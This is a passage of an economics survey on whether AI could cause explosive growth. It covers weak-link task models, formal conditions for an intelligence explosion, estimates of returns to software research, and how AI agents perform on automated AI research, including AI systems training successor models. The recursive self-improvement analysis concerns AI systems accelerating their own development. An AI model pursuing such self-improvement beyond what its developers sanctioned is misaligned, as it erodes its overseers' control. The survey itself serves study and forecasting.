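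In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. This estimate multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then produces explosive growth. An appendix puts the chance of explosive growth at about 30%, so "more than 10%" seems to be a lower bound, not a best guess. AI progress since 2021 mainly affects the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time.

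## How much do tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth?

AI could become extremely good at most work and still raise output only modestly if people have to do the rest. Jones illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle. Better engines would not have saved it. In an economy, the weak links are essential tasks that improve slowly, and their effect on growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

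### Infinite output of some tasks

Jones and Tonetti model output as a combination of many tasks. Without the weights they give to more and less important tasks, their production function is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + ...)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term gets smaller as its output grows. With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the function becomes

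Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

Suppose a firm produces 10 units of design and 10 units of assembly. Its output is 1 / (0.1 + 0.1), or 5. If design becomes a thousand times more productive, output rises to 9.99. If design becomes infinitely productive, its term disappears and output is 10, the amount of assembly. Only more assembly can raise output further. If σ were 1 or more, an infinite amount of design would make output infinite.

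In this model, tasks complement one another, but a machine can fully replace a person within a single task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. AI can therefore take over any number of tasks without making the remaining ones less necessary.

### The gain from infinitely productive AI

The same function shows how much the economy would gain if AI became infinitely productive at part of its work. Group the terms into work that AI takes over and everything else. In competitive markets, each group's part of the total equals its cost share, so AI's group makes up s of the total and the rest makes up 1 − s. When output from the AI group becomes infinite, its term falls to zero and leaves

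Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti assume that AI takes over tasks that account for half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
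| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At a σ of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use, infinitely productive cognitive work makes the economy 19% larger. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.8% a year, and then the gain ends. Even 95% automation gives a 3.6-fold gain, or about 6.6% a year over 20 years. The results depend heavily on σ, though, and at 0.75 the last row would be enough for explosive growth.

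The formula also leaves out the workers whom AI replaces, since it holds the output of all other work fixed. Cunningham (2025) instead assumes a fixed amount of working time, which people can move between tasks. If AI instantly does a third of someone's work, that person can spend the freed hours on the other two thirds and produce at least 50% more, even if the tasks are perfect complements.

The same adjustment matters for the whole economy. If AI did half of all human work and the displaced people moved into the other half, the labour available there would double. With capital's tasks unchanged, the gain would be 48% instead of 19% at a σ of 0.3, and 100% instead of 50% at a σ of 0.5. The lower figures are better guides to the short run, because retraining office workers as electricians or nurses takes years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a hundredfold gain from automating 90% of tasks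 at a σ of 0.5, while the formula gives only tenfold, because their calculation also moves workers into the remaining tasks.

Individual jobs also have weak links, which makes it hard to measure how much work AI could take over. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that researchers usually score an occupation's exposure to AI by averaging over its tasks. Two occupations with the same average can fare very differently if, in one of them, a step that AI cannot do holds up all the others. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the parts of their job other than reading scans.

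### What past automation contributed

The formula describes a single change, but machines have been taking over tasks for centuries. To measure how much this contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023 into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from anything else that raises productivity. Machines that improve faster than people add an extra gain, which matters more as machines do more of the work.

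They needed to know what share of tasks machines did at each date, which official statistics don't record. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in which a language model looks up and summarises sources, instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature. For the car industry, for example, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950, still exist today and could in principle be done by people. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did every ten years from 1957 to 2017, and averaged the answers.

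For private business as a whole, the estimated share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67% to 19%, or about 1.7% a year.

That automation rate explains nearly all the measured growth in labour productivity. When machines take over a task, workers concentrate on fewer tasks, and their productivity rises by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. This gives 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4% a year, while measured growth was 2.3%. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so people hardly got better at the tasks they kept. Since TFP still grew by 1.2% a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti find the low figure for people plausible, because a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices than one in 1950.

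The method assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as calculation, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

They also estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of TFP growth would not have happened. Better machines would have made the automated tasks ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. By this estimate, most past growth came from applying improving machines to more tasks.

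These results depend heavily on the language model's answers. If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error, but repetition would not reveal a bias that every answer shares.

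### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research uses a fixed share of output, so automating production automates research as well. They assume ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, and set σ at 0.3.

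In the simulation that continues past automation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti report that growth in income per person starts at 2% and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth.

The long-run outcome depends on how many tasks machines eventually do. If they do every task, income becomes infinite at a finite date. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk on the paper, puts that date about two centuries away. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the baseline, which lies between these two cases, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so economists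 could not tell from the next few decades of data which one the economy was on.

The other simulation assumes that machines in every industry improve as quickly as they did in computer and electronics manufacturing, 9.5 points a year faster than people. This is the most direct extrapolation of computing progress to the whole economy. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and presents a newer run with faster growth than in the March paper.

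| Machines improve as in the computer industry | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2050, compared with steady 2% growth | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

In the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They call this explosive growth, although it is a singularity and growth can pass 30% a year well before it. The May figures imply average growth of about 25% a year in the 2040s, up from about 14% in March, so annual growth passes 30% before 2050.

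The May run changed the slower simulation much less. The slower simulation's gain by 2060 is now 15%, compared with 13% in March and 19% in January. The fast simulation's results are still very sensitive to the calibration, so it is mainly useful for showing that an acceleration of this size can take decades even under favourable assumptions.

The simulated economy starts in 2020 with growth already more than twice the actual rate. The US economy did not make that jump, so the simulated dates are better read as years after a switch that has not yet happened. If the switch happened in 2026, the March version's singularity would move to the 2060s.

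"Moore's Law Everywhere" is also milder than its name suggests, because its gap of 9.5 points a year is far below the 49% annual gain in computing per dollar. Productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year, and up to 9 points of that came from the baseline, which Jones and Tonetti do not apply to the rest of the economy.

### How quickly the weak links disappear

Growth is slow in the simulations because it depends on how fast people's share of tasks shrinks. If machines become so productive that the tasks they do cost almost nothing, output is limited by the tasks left to people. When the number of those tasks halves, twice as many workers can do each one. Each halving multiplies output by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, if σ is 0.3, and by 4 if σ is 0.5.

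At the historical pace, people's share of tasks halves about every 40 years, which gives growth of roughly 2.5% a year. Growth of 30% would require the share to halve about every four years at a σ of 0.3, or every five years at 0.5. At the four-year rate, people's share would fall from 19% of tasks in 2023 to about 3% after ten years and 0.5% after twenty. Anyone extrapolating to explosive growth is therefore assuming that machines will take over the remaining human tasks about ten times as fast as before.

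The feedback between automation and research can supply some of that speed. Jones and Tonetti measure its strength with Φ, the exponent that determines whether growth keeps accelerating. They approximate it as

Φ = (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate

For the slow simulation, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or just under 1, and for the fast one it is about 2. A precise calculation gives 0.95 and 2.06. In the baseline ending, growth in the slow simulation would therefore settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long transition. Under the approximation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.33 would push Φ past 1 and produce a singularity instead. But with Φ that close to 1, either outcome is too distant to make much difference this century.

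In the fast simulation, the simple formula predicts a singularity in 23 years, while the full model takes almost 40 to reach one. The weak links explain the difference, because growth cannot take off until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

### Objections to the slow path

The simplest way to get faster growth from this model is to assume that machines take over human tasks sooner. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The historical rate of automation comes from specialised machines, and the data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much.

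Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, partly because of METR's time-horizon trend. But METR measures work done on a computer, so its trend is weak evidence about wiring or nursing. Jones illustrates how long physical tasks can take to automate with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a US government race in 2005.

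If the number of unautomated tasks halves every 40 years, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts growth from about 2.5% to 3.5% a year, whereas automating ten times as fast lifts it to nearly 30%. These figures count against Bayesian Investor's further argument that the low σ causes almost all of the slow growth and the automation rate little of it. According to Bayesian Investor, a later draft of the paper lowers σ to 0.2 and still reaches 13% growth by 2040 in the fast simulation.

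Another objection is that inventors would concentrate on the weak links because fixing them would be the most profitable. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that ideas in the model instead improve machines at all tasks together. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports the objection with a model in which machines improve as they collect data. When tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks with the least data, so those tasks catch up and automation keeps expanding. This outweighs the Baumol effect, the tendency of spending to shift towards work that improves slowly. However, inventors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the measured rate of 1.7% a year already includes their response to it. For the objection to hold, AI would have to make weak links easier to fix as well as more profitable.

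Coey's objection about research is harder to answer from past data. The simulations keep the difficulty of finding ideas fixed, although AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If AI raised λ/β, the exponent for the long-run payoff from extra research, from a third to a half and changed nothing else, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then end in a singularity, but under the simple formula it would be about 120 years away if growth started at 2%. More productive research would therefore speed up growth soon only if it also greatly sped up automation.

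The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI systems that mainly improve AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts it with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation can produce a singularity despite bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti describe their simulations as "inherently speculative" and regard the two models as extremes, with the real transition probably somewhere between them.

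Coey further suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate kind of labour. The model already lets machines fully replace people within any task, so digital workers would change the results only if they could move into the remaining human tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Coey also proposes that people and AI might do the weak-link tasks together, with better AI making the people more productive. Merali's experiments with translators and consultants found such an effect, but doubling the computing used to train the AI made assisted workers only 2–4% faster.

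### New tasks and tasks that stay human

The model has a fixed list of tasks, while new ones keep appearing in real economies. Jones and Tonetti argue that new tasks would not necessarily help, because when tasks are complements, another essential task can be another weak link. Their model instead allows new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers moved from tilling by hand to ploughing with oxen and then to satellite-guided tractors. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and it made many of the same predictions.

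The fixed list includes only tasks that existed in 1950, so it excludes newer work such as maintaining websites. If people do most of that newer work, the true share of automated tasks is below 81%, and past automation was slower than estimated.

People may keep doing some tasks without slowing growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers AI that can do all economically valuable work and separates tasks that are essential for growth from those that are not. As computing expands, the economy automates all the essential tasks and may leave some of the others to people. Output then grows with computing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In Restrepo's terms, Jones and Tonetti's assumption that people always do 3% of tasks implies slower growth only if those tasks are essential.

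Kindergarten teaching and professional sport could still hold back measured growth if people keep wanting humans to do them. In a 2025 talk, Jones said he expected audiences to keep preferring the footballer Lionel Messi to robots. As everything else gets cheaper, households might spend a rising share of their income on human performers and carers. Real GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending, so it would then slow even while the output of machines accelerated.

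### What is known about σ

No one has measured σ directly across all the tasks in an economy, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. The studies' estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

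In a 2022 review of many studies, Sebastian Gechert and colleagues argued for an average σ of 0.3. Other recent estimates are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The share of income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, which also suggests a σ below 1. This evidence makes it unlikely that σ is above 1, but it does not settle whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.5. The gain from automating all cognitive work is 19% if σ is 0.3 and 50% if it is 0.5.

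The evidence on σ also comes from an economy without general-purpose AI, but it is still relevant because σ describes how tasks combine, regardless of who does them. A hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing whether doctors or machines make the diagnosis. Past estimates would be misleading if AI let firms drop tasks altogether. For example, a company with no staff could do without payroll, recruitment and most meetings.

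Data on AI spending can also make σ look higher than it is. Demirer and colleagues found that when the price of AI falls, customers' use of it rises slightly more than proportionally, which by itself suggests a σ just above 1. But cheaper AI also takes over tasks that people used to do, and this adds to its use even if σ across tasks is 0.3. If σ is that low, AI's share of spending can keep rising only while there are new tasks for it to take over.

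## Could automated AI research set off explosive growth?

The weak-link simulations treat all technologies alike, but AI companies are trying to speed up AI research in particular. A better AI system can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas a better chip can't be used until factories produce it. If this feedback loop were strong enough, it could expand AI labour much faster than past automation did.

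I. J. Good, a British mathematician, set out the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

The conclusion also assumes that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If the second machine is 50% better than the first, the third 25% better than the second, the fourth 12.5% better than the third, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than 2.4 times as good as the first.

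### Self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips

Whether the improvements shrink depends on β, the measure of diminishing returns to research. Take a company whose AI systems do all of its software research on a fixed number of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the idea production function, with no duplication of effort, gives

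growth rate of efficiency = c × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency and c is a constant. As the software improves, the growth rate of A rises if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and falls if β is above 1. The table shows how much more efficient the software becomes if its efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| Time since full automation | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
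|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 times | 3 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 years | 38,000 times | 81 times | 23 times |
| 10 years | infinite after 4.6 years | 59,000 times | 330 times |

The three paths are hard to tell apart after a year, but only the one with β = 0.8 is an explosion.

Accelerating growth need not reach a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) shows that a singularity requires the time between AI generations to shrink towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, ten years contain at most 120 generations, and 120 finite improvements produce a finite result.

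Long training runs make it hard to shorten a generation that much. Chan and colleagues point out that developers could instead keep improving one model after its initial training, but they don't know how far that approach can go.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the calculation from software to the whole economy. They call growth "explosive" when it is superexponential, whatever its rate. The condition is

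f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over. The subscripts stand for the production of final output (Y), software research (S), research on computing hardware (H) and research on all other technology (A). Each β measures diminishing returns in its field of research, and 1 − α is labour's share of income, about 0.6.

The left-hand side is the further percentage increase in AI labour that an initial 1% increase eventually causes. The supply of AI labour depends on spending on chips, how much computing each dollar buys and how efficient the software is. A 1% increase in AI labour raises software research by f_S%, which in the long run makes software f_S/β_S% more efficient. Hardware research works the same way.

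In production, the same 1% increase in AI labour directly raises output by 0.6 × f_Y%. The extra output pays for more ordinary machines, which bring the total gain to f_Y%, and spending on chips rises with output. Research on other technology also raises output, which gives the last term. If the four terms add up to more than 1, each round of growth in AI labour leads to a larger one.

Davidson and colleagues set β_S to 1 for software, β_H to 0.2 for computing hardware and β_A to 3.1 for other technology, based on the history of each field. With these values, doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, makes hardware 32 times better and improves other technology by 25%.

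| Where AI takes over tasks | Contribution if AI does every task | Share of tasks needed to reach the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.54 | cannot reach it |
| All four equally | 7.54 | 13% |

Growth therefore accelerates if AI takes over more than 13% of workers' tasks everywhere, or more than 20% in hardware research alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add in their plain-language summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth. So the effect of automation is modest at first but increases rapidly near the threshold.

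The 13% threshold depends heavily on hardware's low β, which reflects decades of very fast progress in chips. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 28%. New hardware also takes years to manufacture and install, so the hardware feedback loop is much slower than the software one.

### Full software automation and the six-year singularity

If AI does all software research and nothing else, the left-hand side is exactly 1 and software efficiency grows at a constant rate, as in the middle column of the first table. Growth would fade if β_S were slightly higher and accelerate if AI also automated a little work elsewhere.

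Davidson and colleagues simulate the accelerating case with full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors. The terms add up to 1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.03, or 1.33, and output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. The 0.25 from hardware research makes up about three quarters of the excess over 1.

The simulation begins with software research already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to automate it. It also keeps each β at its historical value no matter how far technology advances, and it sets σ to 1, so the tasks left to people never hold back output. Korinek, one of the four economists, also led the Anthropic scenarios, in which faster research adds little by 2030.

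Davidson and colleagues say that if the condition is met by only a small margin, output may take many decades to become infinite.

### What happens with bottlenecks

Weak links reduce f as AI labour becomes plentiful. Suppose AI does tasks that make up 13% of costs, and σ is 0.5. If AI labour becomes ten times more abundant while human labour stays the same, the cost share of those tasks falls to about 1.5%. A further 1% increase in AI labour then raises output by only 0.015%, which weakens the loop.

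Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this effect. Reaching the 13% threshold therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration. With bottlenecks, acceleration depends on the pace of automation as well as its level, and the historical pace was slow.

### Measuring the returns to software research

Economists usually report the returns to software research as r, which equals 1/β_S when researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Software progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

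| Field | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The chess estimate corresponds roughly to the β = 1.2 column of the first table, where growth fades, and the vision estimate to the β = 0.8 column, where a singularity occurs in under five years.

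Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and they disagree about both. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to 10-fold for all software improvements together. If research effort triples every year, as they assume, those gains imply an r from 0.4 to 2.1.

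Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation if nothing else limited it. If progress starts at a threefold yearly gain, the simple equation gives a tenfold rise in pace after 1.7 years when r is 1.9 and after almost five years when r is 1.2. A tenfold rise within about 1.5 years therefore requires returns near the top of the range or a jump in speed when automation arrives.

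Acceleration is still possible if r is slightly below 1, because automation in other sectors can make up the shortfall. With the chess estimate of 0.83, full software automation plus 2.6% automation in the other sectors would still meet Davidson and colleagues' condition. But acceleration would then depend on the slower feedback loops through hardware and investment.

### Experiments need chips too

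An AI agent doing research needs computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Running more agents on the same chips leaves less computing power for each agent's experiments.

Cost shares give a rough idea of how much this matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, 1% more research labour adds only about 0.33% to research effort. With computing fixed, software progress would then accelerate only if r, measured against all research inputs, were above 3. None of the central estimates in the table is that high.

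The threshold would rise further if experiments had to grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Some new methods may also work only at large scale. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model's capability equals its training computing power multiplied by the smaller of that computing power and the quality of its algorithms. If training computing power stays at 100 units, better algorithms raise capability only until their quality reaches 100.

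There are two replies. First, developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models, and they might find different ones if computing power stopped growing. Second, small experiments can lead to methods that work at full scale. For example, developers of large models, including Kimi K2, have adopted the Muon optimizer, a training method from a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible (METR, 2026).

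Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared how companies responded to changes in relative prices to try to measure how well researchers can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. Companies could learn more by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then comparing the teams' progress.

### Dividing the work among millions of agents

Standard growth models also assume that any increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that adds engineers to raise its productivity. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

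Trammell therefore adds another input, the technology for dividing research and recombining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research effort then equals the smaller of the number of researchers available and the number that can usefully work at once.

Whether and when growth explodes depends on how quickly the technology for dividing work improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it falls behind the number of researchers but improves faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

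AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others, and agents can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to give research a large one-time boost but not to remove the limit. Copies of the same model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

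Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, partly because each AI researcher can also become better at choosing what to study. The doubt is mainly about when this will happen. Nobody has yet measured the point at which extra agents stop helping, but researchers could find it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period.

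### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The standard models add up researchers' labor, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI model would be as good as a better one.

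Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that complement one another and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work each unit of computing does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks. Software progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, and fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

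Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives the return of 1.07 in the table, just enough for acceleration. But this counts only staff and leaves out the computing used for experiments. If research inputs as a whole tripled each year, the return would be about 0.84, too low for acceleration.

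To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that each model can do every research task up to a certain length. Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over about 60% of the research work people still do. After removing the part of the trend that comes from increased computing power, Tadepalli puts the return at 3.45, again with 1 as the threshold. This estimate uses a σ of 0.61, and with Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the return would be about 1.9.

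The assumption about task length is the weakest part of this estimate. METR's tasks have clear goals, but much of research is deciding what to try. A short task of that kind can be harder for AI than a long programming job.

Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

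Ord thinks the standard models may understate how fast progress could become. They describe an explosion in the number of AI workers but not in their intelligence, and companies could work on both.

### How AI agents perform as researchers

AI agents are already useful for research that consists of trying many small changes and measuring the results. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program in two days. The agent kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. In its analogy, such improvements are apples on a tree, and AI can pick those below a certain height but may soon run out of them.

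Since May 2024, contestants in the NanoGPT contest have set 77 successive records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. By April 2026, AI agents had received credit for four of the recent records. METR warns that such tests can exaggerate an agent's inventiveness, because its training data may have included the solutions or the ideas behind them.

When the AI company Prime Intellect ran a version of the contest without internet access, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than other models, but none of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that the gap appeared at every stage of the research, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results.

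Agents did poorly when they had to manage a whole research project. In July 2026, researchers from Princeton and other universities gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for AI use. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the papers' authors scored the work 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

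The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they kept pursuing ideas that were not working, and neither spent half its budget. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults before the authors did, but the agents largely failed to fix them. The research team plans to repeat the test regularly to see how quickly such weaknesses disappear, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers are a small sample, and the models were not the newest available by the end of the year.

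AI companies report more success inside their own research teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model that carried out the later stages of another model's training from fairly vague instructions. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by its staff, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

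A company's own measurements in a setting its staff know well are not directly comparable with an outside test on an unfamiliar problem. Agents may choose the next step in an established project well but fail to notice that the whole project is misguided.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI can speed up research without setting off explosive growth. For progress to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must raise research output enough to produce the next improvement, even if the company adds no chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, if a 1% increase in research effort raises software efficiency by 1% (r = 1), a model that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index must make research at least 15% more productive. This is because a one-point gain takes about 15% more software efficiency, and therefore about 15% more research effort.

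The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. That comes to about 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would imply only 2% to 4% a point, and the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* similarly estimates that it needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

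These averages cover a period when AI was quickly becoming more useful, so newer models may be closer to the threshold. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra computing as the cause.

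The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis and most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, so outsiders cannot check either conclusion. The doubling also doesn't show that the feedback loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was adding chips at the same time.

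Public records of algorithmic progress do not show the same acceleration. In August 2026, METR (2026) examined seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT contest, image classification, text compression and a chess program. AI had contributed to two of them, but METR found no clear change in any trend. The series measure progress on fixed, mostly small problems, while the study of Anthropic included three unreleased models stronger than any public one.

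AI research could also accelerate for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues note, for example, that engineers can at most double the speed of a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity. If AI improves only some of the methods that go into a model, the methods it cannot improve eventually limit the total gain.

Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might not spread to the wider economy. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI, which is mostly digital work whose results a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues expect such narrow abilities to accelerate before the broader abilities that most output depends on. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, this case corresponds to f_S close to 1 and the other three shares close to zero. Software then improves quickly, but output hardly changes until AI also takes over tasks in production or in other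 kinds of research.

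## Can investment, energy and physical production keep up?

AI software runs on chips that somebody has to pay for, manufacture and supply with electricity. Much of the growth in computing has come from companies spending more each year, and that spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

### The limit on AI's share of GDP

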